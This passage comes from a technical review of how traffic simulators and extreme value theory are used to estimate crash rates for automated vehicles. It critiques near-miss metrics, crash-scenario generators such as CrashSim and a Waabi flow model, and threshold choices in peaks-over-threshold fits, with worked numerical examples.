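The main uncertainty would then be which real rate to compare against. The simulated drivers follow patterns from German highways, while the baseline comes from US statistics. The simulator also counts every contact between vehicles, while police reports miss many minor ones. The simulated rate of 3.1 has a wide interval, so it is compatible with both rates for an average American vehicle, which are 3.3 per million miles for police-reported crashes and 7.1 with unreported ones included. The simulated rates of 1.3 and 3.1 are also close to the 1.28 and 4.06 from the independent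 study of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers. But the possible baselines range from 2 to 7, so the simulation was likely to agree with at least one of them.

### Wrong scale or wrong shape

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of the normal distribution to its light tail. But the tail ratio of 71,000 implies that the network also contributed, by predicting standard deviations that were too small in some data sets. If the predicted standard deviations were correct, the scaled deviations would have a variance of 1.

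Under the shifted power law, the variance is

a² × [1/(1 + 2k) − 2/(1 + k) + 1]

For the Waymo recordings, a is 4.111 and k is −0.230, which gives a variance of 4.3. The typical deviation was about twice as large as the network predicted. The fitted power law puts 3.1% of values beyond five predicted standard deviations, while a normal distribution with a variance of 4.3 puts 1.6% there. Correcting the scale alone reduces the underestimate of these large deviations from a factor of tens of thousands to a factor of two.

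The distribution's shape matters more farther into the tails. The fitted power law puts 0.47% of values beyond ten predicted standard deviations, while the wider normal distribution puts 1.4 in a million there. The shape also matters more in some data sets than in others. For acceleration along the lane at the first German highway site, the fitted variance is 1.13, so the predicted scale was nearly right. The power law still puts 0.5% of values beyond five predicted standard deviations, about 2,000 times as many as a normal distribution with the same variance.

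Heavy tails therefore remain a plausible explanation for the lack of crashes on the simulated highway, but the experiment did not isolate their effect. The fitted variances range from 1.1 to 8.7 at five of the six German sites, and the variance is infinite at the sixth. A simulation with normal deviations of the right size, which the experiment did not include, might have produced some crashes. If it had produced two per million miles, the model would have needed only a better estimate of the standard deviation.

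It is also unclear whether the simulated crashes happen realistically. Because the simulator draws a new deviation for each car at every step, its hard braking may come in brief jolts instead of sustained stops. Chen and colleagues' equations for updating each car contain no limit for tire grip, so a single draw can also make a car brake harder than any real car could. If the four crashes came from such jolts, the model could have the right crash rate and still give misleading results for an automated car that handles brief jolts much better or much worse than long stops.

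### Near misses as a target and as a test

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they allow a test with many more events, as in the comparison at the Michigan roundabout, but they lose this advantage once developers train on them. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, describe a simulated driver for urban intersections that takes into account which vehicles the driver can see. They train and evaluate it on the same five measures of an encounter: the time-to-collision (TTC) and relative speed when a driver starts to adjust speed, the same two quantities when the adjustment ends, and the length of the adjustment. Its distributions of these measures were 40% to 87% closer to the recorded ones than those of SMART, which they ran with placeholder map data.

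This match is fitted too, and the form of the reward may make rare encounters too rare in simulation. For each measure, the reward is the share of recorded encounters that fall in the same range as the simulated one. If 30% of recorded encounters end with a TTC between 3 and 4 seconds and 0.1% end with one below 1 second, a simulated encounter in the first range earns 300 times the reward of one in the second. The best strategy under this reward alone is to land in the most common range every time, not to reproduce the recorded frequencies. Hu and colleagues limit how far training can move the agent from its imitation of recorded drivers, and they reward some randomness, which counteracts the effect. They also penalize closeness to other vehicles, which probably makes near misses even rarer.

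A stronger test would be to tune or train a simulator at some sites and predict the number of crashes at others. Yan and colleagues could apply the acceptance probabilities from Ann Arbor to another busy roundabout and compare the simulated crash rate with police records there. Twenty-five recorded crashes would give the real rate at the second site with a standard error of 20%. That is precise enough to show whether the probabilities transfer even roughly, and a busy roundabout may have that many crashes within a few years.

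*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) estimates crash frequency at intersections from simulated near misses. It compares a learned traffic model with the Wiedemann model, an older set of rules for how drivers follow one another. Vehicles in the Wiedemann model follow nearly identical paths, while those in the learned model vary much as real ones do. Both models passed the usual check on traffic volume, which tolerates an error of about 16% at 1,000 vehicles an hour. A simulator with no near misses could also pass that check, so the learned model's advantage has to be judged by its near misses and how well they predict recorded crashes.

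## Models built from crash records or from the causes of crashes

Ordinary recordings contain few examples of the behavior that leads to crashes, so some researchers use records of crashes and near-crashes, and others model causes such as a driver looking away at the wrong moment. Crash records show which types of crash occur, how fast the vehicles were going and whether anyone braked, but not how often crashes happen, because they leave out all the driving that ended safely. For example, *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a system that rebuilds crashes in simulation from the diagrams and text of NHTSA crash reports. In one report, a car hits a deer that suddenly crosses the road. The report has enough detail to reconstruct the collision, but it can't be used to work out how many other drivers met a deer and stopped in time.

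An estimated failure rate needs both form and frequency. For an automated vehicle that takes the place of a human driver, it can be written as

R_agent = R_human × s + N

Here R_human is the crash rate of human drivers, s is the share of their crashes that the agent would also have had, and N is the agent's rate of crashes that a human driver would not have had. Crash records help estimate s. If s is 10% and human drivers have 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, the first term is 0.33 crashes per million miles. Records of human crashes contain no information about N, which includes crashes like that of the simulated car that stopped after a cut-in and pulled away so slowly that another car hit it.

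The share s is also wrong if the recorded crashes are an unrepresentative sample. *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) compares three databases. GIDAS, from Germany, covers only crashes with injuries, and CISS, from the United States, covers only crashes in which at least one car needed towing, so both contain too many severe crashes. SHRP 2 includes minor contacts, but none of its rear-end crashes changed the front car's speed by more than 7.4 m/s. Some recorded speeds may also be guesses. In 15% of the cases for which Wu and colleagues had data on both cars, mostly from GIDAS, the following car's speed five seconds before impact was recorded as exactly 50 km/h, perhaps because investigators lacked evidence and assumed it was driving at the speed limit.

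### The Waabi model: from ordinary scenes to near misses

*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company, that turns ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 ordinary 20-second recordings and about 500 recordings of sudden cut-ins, hard braking and similar events. Because 500 is so few, they added about 10,000 simulated scenarios in which one car is scripted to cut in or brake hard.

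Training has two stages. In the first, a network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each road user's behavior into a list of numbers, the latent code, and to turn the code back into steering and acceleration. One part of the network predicts a code from only the map and past motion, while another computes it from the whole scenario, including what happens next.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the autoencoder and train a flow-matching model on dangerous scenarios only. Z₀ is the code predicted from the past, and Z₁ is the code of the dangerous continuation. The model receives points on the straight line between them, Z_t = (1 − t)Z₀ + tZ₁, and learns to predict the velocity Z₁ − Z₀. To generate a new scenario, it starts from the predicted code of an ordinary scene, follows the learned velocities to t = 1 and decodes the result. Stopping at t = 0.5 gives a milder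 version.

Gong and colleagues compared the model with the autoencoder alone and with STRIVE, an earlier method that searches for latent codes that make other cars hit the agent. They counted a near miss when the smallest time-to-collision (TTC) with the car ahead was below 3 seconds.

| Method | Scenarios with a near miss | Road users in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 22.9% | 0.7% |
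| Autoencoder trained only on dangerous scenarios | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| Flow model | 45.8% | 1.6% |

The test used about 100 held-out dangerous recordings, so the near-miss percentages have standard errors of about five points. The flow model's speeds and accelerations were closer to the recorded ones than STRIVE's, but its jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) was farther off. The scripted scenarios helped the flow model produce near misses, which occurred in 35.4% of cases with real dangerous scenarios alone, 39.5% with scripted ones alone, and 58.3% when 40% or 60% of the scenarios were real.

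The model doesn't account for how often crashes or near misses occur. It learned from near misses rather than crashes, because none of the recordings contains a collision, and the researchers treat a higher share of near misses as better instead of comparing it with a real rate. Importance weights can't correct this afterwards, because the only available scenario probabilities come from the autoencoder, and about half of its training scenarios were scripted emergencies.

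### A generator trained on constructed crashes

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, aim to produce crashes of a chosen type. Despite the title, their crash data are synthetic. They created highway crashes from the highD recordings by pairing a car that had just changed lanes with another that had been close to the same spot at a different time, then placing both there at the same moment. For an intersection, they ran a learned traffic model until its road users collided. In each setting, they collected 7,000 crash states for each of three types: frontal impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes.

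These crashes may differ greatly from real ones. The two highway drivers never met, so neither reacted to the other. The intersection crashes may come from small errors that build up in closed-loop simulation.

The method describes each pair of vehicles by seven numbers: two for relative position, two for relative heading, the difference in speed and both speeds. An autoencoder compresses these to five, and in the compressed form the crash types fall into separate clusters. During a simulation, an ordinary motion predictor controls the traffic. At each time step, the program measures how far the predicted situation is from the cluster for the chosen crash type. If the distance is below a threshold, it adjusts the predictor's parameters in 30 small steps to bring the predicted motion closer to the cluster.

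Lu and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that picks whichever of the predictor's candidate motions looks most like a crash. The table gives the share of runs that ended in the chosen type of crash.

| Chosen type | Highway, simpler method | Highway, new method | Intersection, simpler method | Intersection, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.2% | 14.7% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
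| Right sideswipe | 0.7% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Frontal impact | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The new method produced more crashes of the chosen type in every case except frontal impacts on the highway. The researchers judge realism by how closely the cars' final relative positions match those in the constructed crashes, so this test can't show whether the results resemble real crashes. They plan to use realistic accident data in future work.

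Lu and colleagues also leave out how often dangerous behavior occurs, although their formula could include it. They describe traffic as a mixture, (1 − γ) × ordinary behavior + γ × dangerous behavior. If γ were the measured probability that a driver starts to behave dangerously, the simulation would yield a crash rate. But their method always sets γ to 0 or 1, depending on a threshold, so changing the threshold changes the crash rate.

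### CrashSim and nuCrash

A third generator, CrashSim, does use the trajectories of real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its library of reconstructed SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes, sorted into 16 types based on a list from NHTSA. The library is too small to train a general crash generator, so CrashSim retrieves one event at a time and adapts it to a new scene.

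The new scenes come from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 urban recordings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, receives an overhead picture of the scene, a written description and NHTSA's statistics on crash types. It then selects a car that could become dangerous and describes what that car might do. The program searches the library for the event with the most similar type and motion. It copies that event's movements, as changes in distance and heading every half second for six seconds, and applies them from the chosen car's current position.

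Finally, a diffusion model trained on nuScenes generates the surrounding traffic. Extra terms guide the chosen car toward the copied path and toward a collision. They also preserve the timing of three stages in the original event: awareness of the risk, emergency response and impact.

The emergency response takes up 32% of the sequence in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the retrieved events. Copying real events therefore recovers half of the missing response. In crashes from two earlier generators, STRIVE and LD-scene, the dangerous car mostly keeps accelerating into the conflict. Such cars do less to avoid a crash than cars on the road would, so an agent that meets them may fail too often.

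Peng and colleagues also compared their mix of crash types with the real mix, using total variation distance, the smallest share of crashes that would have to change category for the two to match. Over five broad categories, the distance was 0.093 with GPT-4o and 0.281 without it. The match is partly fitted, because GPT-4o was given statistics on the real mix. Removing GPT-4o removes both those statistics and its analysis of the scene, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Lane-change crashes were still too common because many nuScenes scenes have cars in adjacent lanes.

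A distance of 0.093 is small for an agent that fails often, but not for one that rarely fails. Even if the crashes within each category were perfectly realistic, the wrong mix of categories could change the estimate of s by up to 9.3 percentage points. If an agent would really have had 5% of human crashes, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 14.3%.

The researchers used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios, and tested five planners on it. On a normalized scale, the best and worst planners scored 0.08 apart in the original nuScenes scenes and 0.58 apart in nuCrash. CrashSim takes its mix of crash types from NHTSA's statistics but leaves out the number of crashes per mile, so the scores are not failure rates. A developer could take the number of crashes per mile from national statistics, much as NeuralNDE's developers took it from local crash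 records to tune their model, but would still lack N.

### Generating crashes from their causes

A crash-causation model combines factors that researchers can measure separately. In *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023) built one for rear-end crashes with four causes: the driver behind looks away from the road, follows too closely, brakes less hard than the car can, or does not react at all.

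Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 m/s. The gap is 50 meters, so the TTC is 5 seconds, and the driver is looking away. The driver looks up 3 seconds later and needs another second to react, which leaves 10 meters. To avoid a crash, the driver must then brake at 10²/(2 × 10) = 5 m/s² or more. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² stops closing in time, while one who brakes at 4 m/s² hits the car ahead at a relative speed of √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 m/s. If the driver had been watching the road, braking would have started with 40 meters left and needed to be only 1.25 m/s².

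In this example, neither the long glance nor the weak braking causes a crash on its own. If the two are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that they coincide, even if nobody has recorded such a crash.

### The test against GIDAS

Bärgman and colleagues based their simulations on 103 rear-end crashes from GIDAS and replaced the following driver's behavior with the model's. They measured crash severity by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the crash. The average delta-v was 10.31 km/h in the generated crashes and 18.5 km/h in GIDAS.

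Much of this gap could arise even if the model were perfect, because GIDAS leaves out crashes without injuries, which are mostly minor. If g(v) is the distribution of delta-v over all crashes and r(v) is the chance that a crash with delta-v of v enters the database, the distribution in the database is proportional to g(v) × r(v). A fair comparison has to weight the generated crashes by r(v) too. After a correction for the missing minor crashes, the generated average rose to 15.53 km/h, which closes 64% of the gap. The remaining 3 km/h could come from an imperfect correction, errors in the reconstructions or a fault in the model.

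The agreement also depends on the share of drivers who do not react, which the researchers assumed to be 10%. These drivers hit the car ahead without slowing down, so their share strongly affects how many severe crashes the model produces.

Severity was a poor check on the frequency of generated crashes. When Bärgman and colleagues used different glance data, the number of generated crashes rose from 4,059 to 9,245, but their severity barely changed. Comparing delta-v with GIDAS would therefore hardly reveal an error in the glance data that made crashes 2.3 times too common.

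The model estimates the relative frequency of crashes, meaning how many more occur if drivers look away for longer. It doesn't estimate crashes per mile, because its starting situations all come from crashes. Estimating that rate would require measuring how often drivers meet such situations in ordinary traffic, including when they avoid a crash.

### Missing causes and dependent causes

Developers can't rely on a learned generator for crashes unlike any in its data. CrashSim receives no crash-based path if no event in the library is similar enough, and the scripted part of Waabi's data contains only cut-ins and hard braking. But a causal model can combine a long glance with weak braking even if no record contains both. If drivers start to use their phones more, developers can also update the model directly by changing the distribution of glances.

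But a causal model never produces a crash whose cause is missing from its list. Wu and colleagues found that in 9.2% of the rear-end crashes in their weighted data, both cars were standing still until the one behind drove into the one in front, as if it were not there. None of the four causes in the GIDAS study describes this well. Such crashes could matter a good deal for an automated car that often waits in traffic.

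Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They modeled the following driver with rules for car-following, glances and braking, and added this unexpected acceleration as another cause. They also weighted crashes from several databases to represent all levels of severity. The largest delta-v in the resulting set of 5,000 synthetic crashes is 13.8 m/s, nearly twice the largest in the SHRP 2 rear-end crashes.

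Wu and colleagues ran 61 statistical comparisons with the weighted data and found two significant differences, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. But one of the two is too large to attribute to chance. Among crashes in which both cars started from rest, the cumulative distributions of the initial gap differed by as much as 0.50, because the simulated drivers seldom moved off when the gap was small. The method also leaves out crash frequency, because it kept only simulations that ended in a crash about five seconds after the start.

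The assumption of independence is as doubtful for long glances and weak braking as for glances and hard stops by the car ahead. If long glances occur in 1% of critical moments and weak braking in 10%, independence would mean that the two coincide in one critical moment in 1,000. But if drivers who look up from a long glance to find a car right in front of them brake harder than usual, and only 2% of them brake weakly, the combination occurs once in 5,000. If long glances are mostly a sign of drowsiness, and half of the drivers who take them brake weakly, it occurs once in 200.

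Recordings that also show the driver's eyes, like those from SHRP 2, could show which is closer to the truth, but they contain few such emergencies. Wu and colleagues adopted a braking model whose parameters come from 13 recorded rear-end events.

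## Estimating crash probability from near misses with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory (EVT) extrapolates from near misses to crashes. Unlike the simulation methods described so far, it does not require knowing how often rare behavior occurs. According to Åsljung, engineers first used EVT to work out what forces a structure must withstand over a long period. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) traces its use in road safety to Songchitruksa and Tarko, who in 2006 estimated right-angle crashes at intersections from post-encroachment times.

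### Why maxima have a limiting distribution

Let M be the largest of n independent values with distribution function F. M is at most x only if every value is at most x, so P(M ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ. As n grows, M moves toward the upper end of the distribution, but the distribution of M, suitably shifted and rescaled, often converges to a limit. Three examples show the three ways this happens.

- Exponential values have P(X > x) = e^(−x). Subtracting ln n from the maximum gives P(M − ln n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)).
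- Power-law values have P(X > x) = x^(−α). Dividing the maximum by n^(1/α) gives (1 − x^(−α)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)).
- Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a maximum just below 1. For negative x, P(n(M − 1) ≤ x) = (1 + x/n)ⁿ, which approaches eˣ.

The general theorem states that if any shift and rescaling leads to a limit that is not a single point, the limit is a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

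G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape parameter, and the formula applies where the expression in square brackets is positive. The distribution has a heavy tail if ξ is positive and ends at μ + σ/|ξ| if ξ is negative. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). The examples have ξ values of 0, 1/α and −1.

One family covers all cases because a maximum of maxima is itself a maximum. The largest value in a year is the largest of the 12 monthly maxima, so the largest of several draws from a limiting distribution must have a distribution of the same form. Only distributions in the GEV family have this property. Åsljung compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which gives the normal distribution a similar role for averages.

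### From maxima to threshold excesses

The same theorem gives the distribution of all values above a high threshold u. For large n, F(x)ⁿ is close to G(x). Taking logarithms, and using ln F ≈ −(1 − F) near the upper end, gives

P(X > x) ≈ (1/n) × [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing this expression at x = u + y by its value at x = u gives the chance that a value already above u exceeds it by more than y:

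P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ), with σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. It has the same shape parameter, ξ, as the GEV distribution for maxima, and it is the exponential distribution, exp(−y/σᵤ), when ξ = 0.

Both results assume that the values are independent and come from the same distribution. Independence can be relaxed if dependence fades quickly with time, although extremes then arrive in clusters. The tail must also be regular enough for a limit to exist, which rules out some whole-number counts, such as the number of coin tosses before the first head. Most smooth textbook distributions satisfy this condition, but a limit theorem doesn't give the threshold above which the formula is accurate. In the theorem, a crash is just another point on the scale. According to Cavadas and colleagues, the implicit assumption is that the process is smooth enough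 to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

### Block maxima or peaks over threshold

To fit the GEV distribution, researchers divide a recording into blocks, such as 20-minute periods, and keep the largest value from each. Åsljung explains that short blocks make the limit theorem a poor approximation, while long blocks leave few maxima to fit. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* that traffic studies have used blocks from two to 20 minutes long, with no consensus on the length.

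The alternative, called peaks over threshold, fits the generalized Pareto distribution to every independent event beyond u. If one block contains three serious near misses, the block method keeps only the worst, while a quiet block still contributes a value that may not be dangerous. Peaks over threshold uses all three near misses and ignores the quiet block, but the analyst must choose the threshold and deal with repeated readings of the same event.

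Some studies mix the two methods. Cavadas et al. and Anis et al. treat each encounter as a block, take its smallest TTC, keep only the values below a limit (1.5 seconds and 3 seconds, respectively), and fit a GEV distribution. But values selected by a threshold should approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. Successive readings of the same two cars also barely differ, so each block holds little more than one independent value. The GEV formula may still fit such data well as a flexible curve, but the limit theorem gives little reason to trust it beyond the observed values.

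### The procedure, step by step

With TTC as the measure and 1.5 seconds as the threshold, peaks over threshold works as follows.

1. Change the sign of every TTC reading, so that X = −TTC. Larger values are now more dangerous, and a crash lies at zero or above.
2. Choose the threshold u = −1.5. An encounter with a TTC of 1.2 seconds then has an excess of 0.3.
3. Keep only the most dangerous reading from each event.
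4. Fit the scale σ and the shape ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood.
5. Compare the fitted distribution with the recorded one, for example by plotting their quantiles against each other.
6. Extrapolate to zero. The chance that a near miss is a crash is p = (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ).
7. Multiply p by the number of near misses in a given period to get the expected number of crashes.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* applies this method to the near misses of simulated vehicles.

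The third step matters because treating 20 readings of one near miss as separate events would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about √20 ≈ 4.5. Keeping only the smallest reading, however, favors readings that measurement error has made too low. If the true TTC stays constant for 20 readings and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the smallest is on average 0.19 seconds too low. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) warn in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce trajectories too unstable for identifying near misses.

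The sixth step treats a crash as a TTC below zero, which nobody can observe. Cavadas and colleagues left recorded crashes out of the fit because a continuous distribution gives no probability to a value of exactly zero. Leaving them out makes the tail look lighter than it is. Entering each crash as an excess of at least 1.5 seconds would be better.

### A worked example

Suppose a camera records 100 near misses with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. The crash probability then depends on the shape parameter.

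| Shape | Near misses below 1 second, of 100 | Near misses below 0.5 seconds, of 100 | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 16 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 19 | 3.6 | 0.67% |
| +0.1 | 21 | 5.6 | 1.7% |

If the 100 near misses took 500 hours to collect, a shape parameter of 0 implies a crash about every 740 hours, +0.1 implies one about every 290 hours, and −0.2 implies no crashes at all.

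These cases are hard to tell apart from the data. For a large number n of near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.1 when n = 100 and ξ = 0. A 95% interval then runs from about −0.2 to +0.2. With the scale held at 0.3 seconds, the crash probability ranges from zero at the bottom of that interval to 3.1% at the top.

Holding the scale fixed exaggerates the uncertainty, because samples that give a high shape estimate tend to give a low scale estimate. With a typical decrease in scale, from 0.36 seconds at a shape of −0.2 to 0.24 seconds at +0.2, the crash probability still rises by a factor of more than 100, from 0.013% to 1.7%.

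Counting the crashes among the recorded near misses also gives an estimate of the crash probability. When the shape is 0 and the sample of n near misses is large, the relative variance is about 81/n for extrapolation and 147/n for counting. Extrapolation therefore needs a little over half as many near misses for the same precision, or about 2,000 for a relative standard error of 20%. If the scale is 0.15 seconds instead, only one near miss in 22,000 is a crash, and extrapolation needs about 42,000 near misses for that precision, about a thirteenth as many as counting. As crashes become rarer, extrapolation needs less data relative to counting but depends more on a formula that nobody has checked that far into the tail.

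### What a negative shape means for a safety claim

With a negative shape, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. In the worked example, a shape of −0.3 puts the limit at an excess of 1 second, which is a TTC of 0.5 seconds. The fitted distribution therefore gives a crash zero probability, however many miles the vehicle drives.

Reporting this as evidence of zero risk would be wrong, because a hundred near misses can easily give a shape estimate of −0.3 when the true shape is −0.1, at which one near miss in 1,000 is a crash. In such a case, the upper end of the confidence interval is more informative than the estimate. Limits on road users' speed and room to maneuver do not by themselves make crashes impossible. For that, something must always stop road users before they touch.

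A distribution with a negative shape still allows crashes if its limit lies beyond zero. Cavadas and colleagues used data from 100 people who passed slower cars on a two-lane road in a driving simulator. In 463 completed passes, the TTC to the oncoming car was below 1.5 seconds at the end of the pass, and nine other passes ended in head-on crashes. The fitted location was −0.993 and the shape −0.236. The paper gives the scale as 0.0383, almost certainly a misprint for 0.383, since the printed value would keep the TTC above about 0.8 seconds. With 0.383, the limit lies 0.63 seconds beyond zero and the crash probability is 1.8%, compared with the 1.9% of these 472 passes that ended in crashes.

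The crashes were not used in the fit, so the model's estimate is a prediction of them. Both the observed share of crashes and the predicted probability are uncertain. With nine crashes, the 95% interval for the true share is 0.7% to 3.1%. The shape parameter has a standard error of 0.05, and moving it to either end of its 95% interval, with the other parameters fixed, changes the predicted probability to 0.24% or 4.0%. Each driver also performed several maneuvers, so the 463 values are not fully independent.

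### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold leaves few events to fit, but a low one includes many ordinary encounters, for which the generalized Pareto formula may be wrong. For the normal distribution, the formula's error shrinks slowly as the threshold rises. The limiting shape parameter is 0, but at any practical threshold the tail curves like one with a negative shape parameter. The table shows this local shape parameter for 10,000 independent normal values, along with the standard error of estimating it from the values above the threshold.

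| Share of values above the threshold | Number of values | Local shape at the threshold | Standard error of a fitted shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 10 | −0.08 | 0.29 |

A fitted shape would be somewhat closer to zero than the local one, because the tail becomes closer to exponential farther up. Still, extrapolating from the 5% threshold with the local shape would rule out any value more than 4.04 standard deviations above the mean, although a normal variable exceeds that level about once in 37,000 draws. The estimate at the 5% threshold has a small standard error but is biased. Moving to the 0.1% threshold removes most of the bias but makes the standard error so large that the estimate is almost useless.

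Analysts usually look for the lowest threshold above which the results stop changing. If the generalized Pareto formula holds above some level, the shape parameter is the same for all higher thresholds, and the average excess changes linearly with the threshold. Plots of both quantities become erratic at high thresholds, where few events remain, so two analysts can easily choose different thresholds.

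Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues tried to make the choice of threshold less subjective in *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*. From four hours of video of a crossing in Athens, they extracted 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, of which 2,348 remained after they removed dependent events and cleaned the data. They compared 12 thresholds on several measures of fit and stability and chose 1.013 seconds, which left 54 events. The estimated risk was 2.1% with a generalized Pareto distribution, 0.6% with another flexible distribution, and 6.9% with a GEV distribution fitted to block maxima. The estimates thus differed between models by a factor of more than ten, even after a careful choice of threshold.

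Kalantari and colleagues also report 0.57 crashes a year for the generalized Pareto model, which matches the site's recorded rate. This match doesn't test the method, because they convert risk to yearly crashes with a calibration that appears to use that record. The yearly figure is about 27 or 28 times the risk in all three models. Without calibration, a 2.1% risk would mean about one crash in four hours, even if it applied only to the 54 most dangerous encounters.

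Others have tried to automate the choice of threshold. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) treats the threshold as another unknown to estimate. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) combine several criteria in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* and apply them to field data from Volvo cars, using a measure based on how hard a car would have to brake. They report the mean time between failures with a confidence interval. Such an interval accounts for the limited number of near misses, but includes uncertainty about the threshold only if the analyst adds it separately.

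### Covariates and pooled sites

Near misses at different speeds or in different weather do not come from one distribution. Suppose that half of all near misses have exponential excesses with a scale of 0.2 seconds and half with a scale of 0.4 seconds. The average excess is 0.3 seconds, as in the worked example at a shape of 0. The crash probability is the average of 0.06% and 2.35%, or 1.2%, compared with 0.67% for a single exponential distribution with the same average excess. The single distribution also would not show that most of the crashes come from the second group.

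EVT models can allow for this with covariates, which are measured circumstances such as speed. A typical model for encounter i is

μᵢ = α₀ + α₁ × speedᵢ and ln σᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × speedᵢ

The logarithm keeps the scale parameter positive. The shape parameter usually has no covariates, because even a single constant value is hard to estimate. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) replaces the straight-line relationship with a curved one.

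A model with covariates that change from minute to minute can estimate crash risk in real time. *A Bayesian generalised extreme value model to estimate real-time pedestrian crash risks* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) calculates a pedestrian crash risk for every cycle of a traffic signal, so that a city could in principle react to a dangerous cycle. These risks can be tested only in total over a great many cycles, because a single cycle with a crash probability of one in 100,000 almost always ends without a crash.

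More covariates mean more parameters, and a single site rarely has enough near misses to estimate them. Hierarchical Bayesian models therefore pool sites. They assume that each site's parameters are drawn from a common distribution, and they estimate that distribution along with the sites. If a site's own estimate has a standard error s and the true values vary between sites with a standard deviation τ, the pooled estimate is roughly

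w × (the site's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average over sites), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

With 45 near misses at a site, the standard error of the shape is about 0.15, so w is 0.1 when τ is 0.05. If the site's own estimate is −0.3 and the average is 0, the pooled estimate is −0.03. With a scale of 0.3 seconds, pooling raises the crash probability from zero to 0.44%. The new value is more believable than zero, but nine tenths of the weight comes from other sites. If the site is unusual, for example because a wall hides approaching cars, pooling conceals much of the difference.

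Kamel, in *Real-time safety and mobility assessment using extreme value theory modeling*, applied a hierarchical model to data from self-driving cars and found that models fitted in one place performed reliably in other places that had little data. Peaks-over-threshold models that combined two near-miss measures clearly outperformed models that used only one. The criterion for comparing models did not use crash records, so these results concern only near misses.

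### Predicting near misses and predicting crashes

The 2024 study by Anis and colleagues uses recordings from Waymo's cars at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It covers 422 encounters between vehicles, with 45 to 108 at each site. The study calculates TTC by assuming that both vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering angle, so the measure also works for turning and crossing paths. The model uses speeds and accelerations as covariates and pools the two sites in each city.

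The recordings are anonymous, so the researchers could not match them to crash records. Instead, they used cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest. The totals over all six sites are as follows.

| TTC below | Predicted encounters | Recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 83 | 76 |
| 0.5 seconds | 22 | 15 |
| 0.3 seconds | 8.8 | 6 |
| 0.2 seconds | 4.8 | 2 |

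The model predicts the number of moderately severe near misses well but increasingly overestimates the number of more severe ones, although observing two events when the model predicts 4.8 could be due to chance. Predicting crashes requires a further extrapolation, from 0.2 seconds to zero, which even the last row does not test.

Adding covariates greatly changed the Phoenix extrapolation from near misses to crashes. The estimated shape rose from −0.55 to about 0.02, and a standard score of fit improved from 225 to 207 (lower is better). For an encounter with all covariates at zero, the published parameters give a crash probability of 0.05% in the model without covariates and about 8% in the model with them. At 8%, the 106 Phoenix encounters would include about eight crashes, which is hard to believe. It also conflicts with the study's cross-validation, which predicts only 2.6 encounters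 below 0.2 seconds at those two sites. The shape estimate from the model with covariates also looks doubtful. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.015 and its interval starts just above zero, which would be expected if the software had allowed only positive shapes, although the stated range was −1 to 1.

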